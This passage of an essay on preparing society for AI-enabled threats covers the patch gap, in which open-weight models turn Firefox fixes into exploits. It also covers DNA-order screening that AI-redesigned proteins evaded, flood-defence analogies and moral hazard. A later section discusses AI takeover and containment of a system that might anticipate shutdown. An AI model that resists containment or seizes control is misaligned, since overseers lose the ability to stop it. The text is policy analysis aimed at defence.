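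Repairing a program can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that a model with public weights could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla made excellent use of the early warning, but its repairs protect people only once the update reaches their computers. The warning gave a well-staffed software maker enough time to act, but many schools needed longer.

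### Biology: slower defences

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She suggested, among other defences, that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen their orders. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed the genes for them. They had warned the software's makers beforehand, and the repaired software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research also called for new screening rules within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline too.

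Evidence from 2026 also suggests that preparation is unfinished. Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons had an eleven-month gap, so one of the measures meant to lengthen the buffer was partly missing. Mengesha and colleagues' 38 per cent gap for biology supports the same conclusion, but it is a small team's estimate of what governments would need, so it is weak evidence of what they have done.

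Biology is harder to defend than software because an update can reach millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine needs trials and factories. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that defenders must make sure their medicines are safe, a constraint attackers don't face.

Some defences work even if nobody knows which pathogen is coming. Suppose each infected person infects three others. One case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (3^10). If masks and cleaner indoor air halve the number each person infects, it leads to about 58 (1.5^10). The outbreak is still growing, but doctors have far more time to identify the disease and develop a treatment. Stockpiling masks is therefore among the best preparations for an unspecified danger, at least if the danger is an airborne disease.

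### When the first failure is final

Dutch planners have had time to learn because the sea rises by millimetres a year and the country recovered from its worst modern flood, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953. The country had acted too late, but engineers had already developed ideas for better defences, and the first new dams were ready within seven years. The government's researchers would prefer to take the next big steps before a disaster.

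Sudden changes are harder to prepare for. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that such changes are less likely to give a signal, and that waiting for one may be too risky when defences take decades to build. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025) still list as an open question whether major instabilities in the climate give useful early warnings. AI developers know even less about what would precede a catastrophe.

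Toner doesn't claim that her approach would deal with an AI takeover, and doubts it would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher are more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that defences would have to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction, and they do not expect defences to reach that standard. A country with excellent cybersecurity but no defence against an engineered virus could still lose most of its people.

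Better hospitals might halve the deaths from a pandemic. But if an AI system permanently takes control, recovery is impossible, so the only useful preparations are those that stop it beforehand. In the pilot, the abilities needed only in the worst scenarios were all forms of containment, such as cutting off a model's computing power. Governments can rehearse containment, but rehearsing against today's models gives limited assurance that it would work on a system that may anticipate the attempt. Preparation is therefore a poor substitute for preventing such a system from being built before anyone can control it.

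### Does preparation excuse recklessness?

Critics can object that preparation makes dangerous development look acceptable. Flood defences create a similar problem, because people build more houses behind a dike when it makes the land safer. If the dike halves the chance of a flood but the total value of the property behind it triples, the expected damage rises by half. Better defences against AI could likewise encourage companies to release riskier models sooner.

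The objection is also about who pays. An AI company earns money from a new model, while banks, schools and volunteers have to fix the software flaws that the model finds. Anthropic gave $4 million to help maintainers of free software, according to Open Source For You, but others have to do most of the remaining work. Governments could require developers to pay more of these costs, and regulators judging whether a model is safe to release could count only defences that already exist.

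These are good reasons to regulate developers as well, but not to neglect preparation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents preparation as a complement to limits on development. Any limit will sometimes fail because a developer cheats, a test misses something or a thief steals the weights. Even under a strict worldwide ban on new models, people could still run the ones they have already downloaded, including the kind that broke into the schools.
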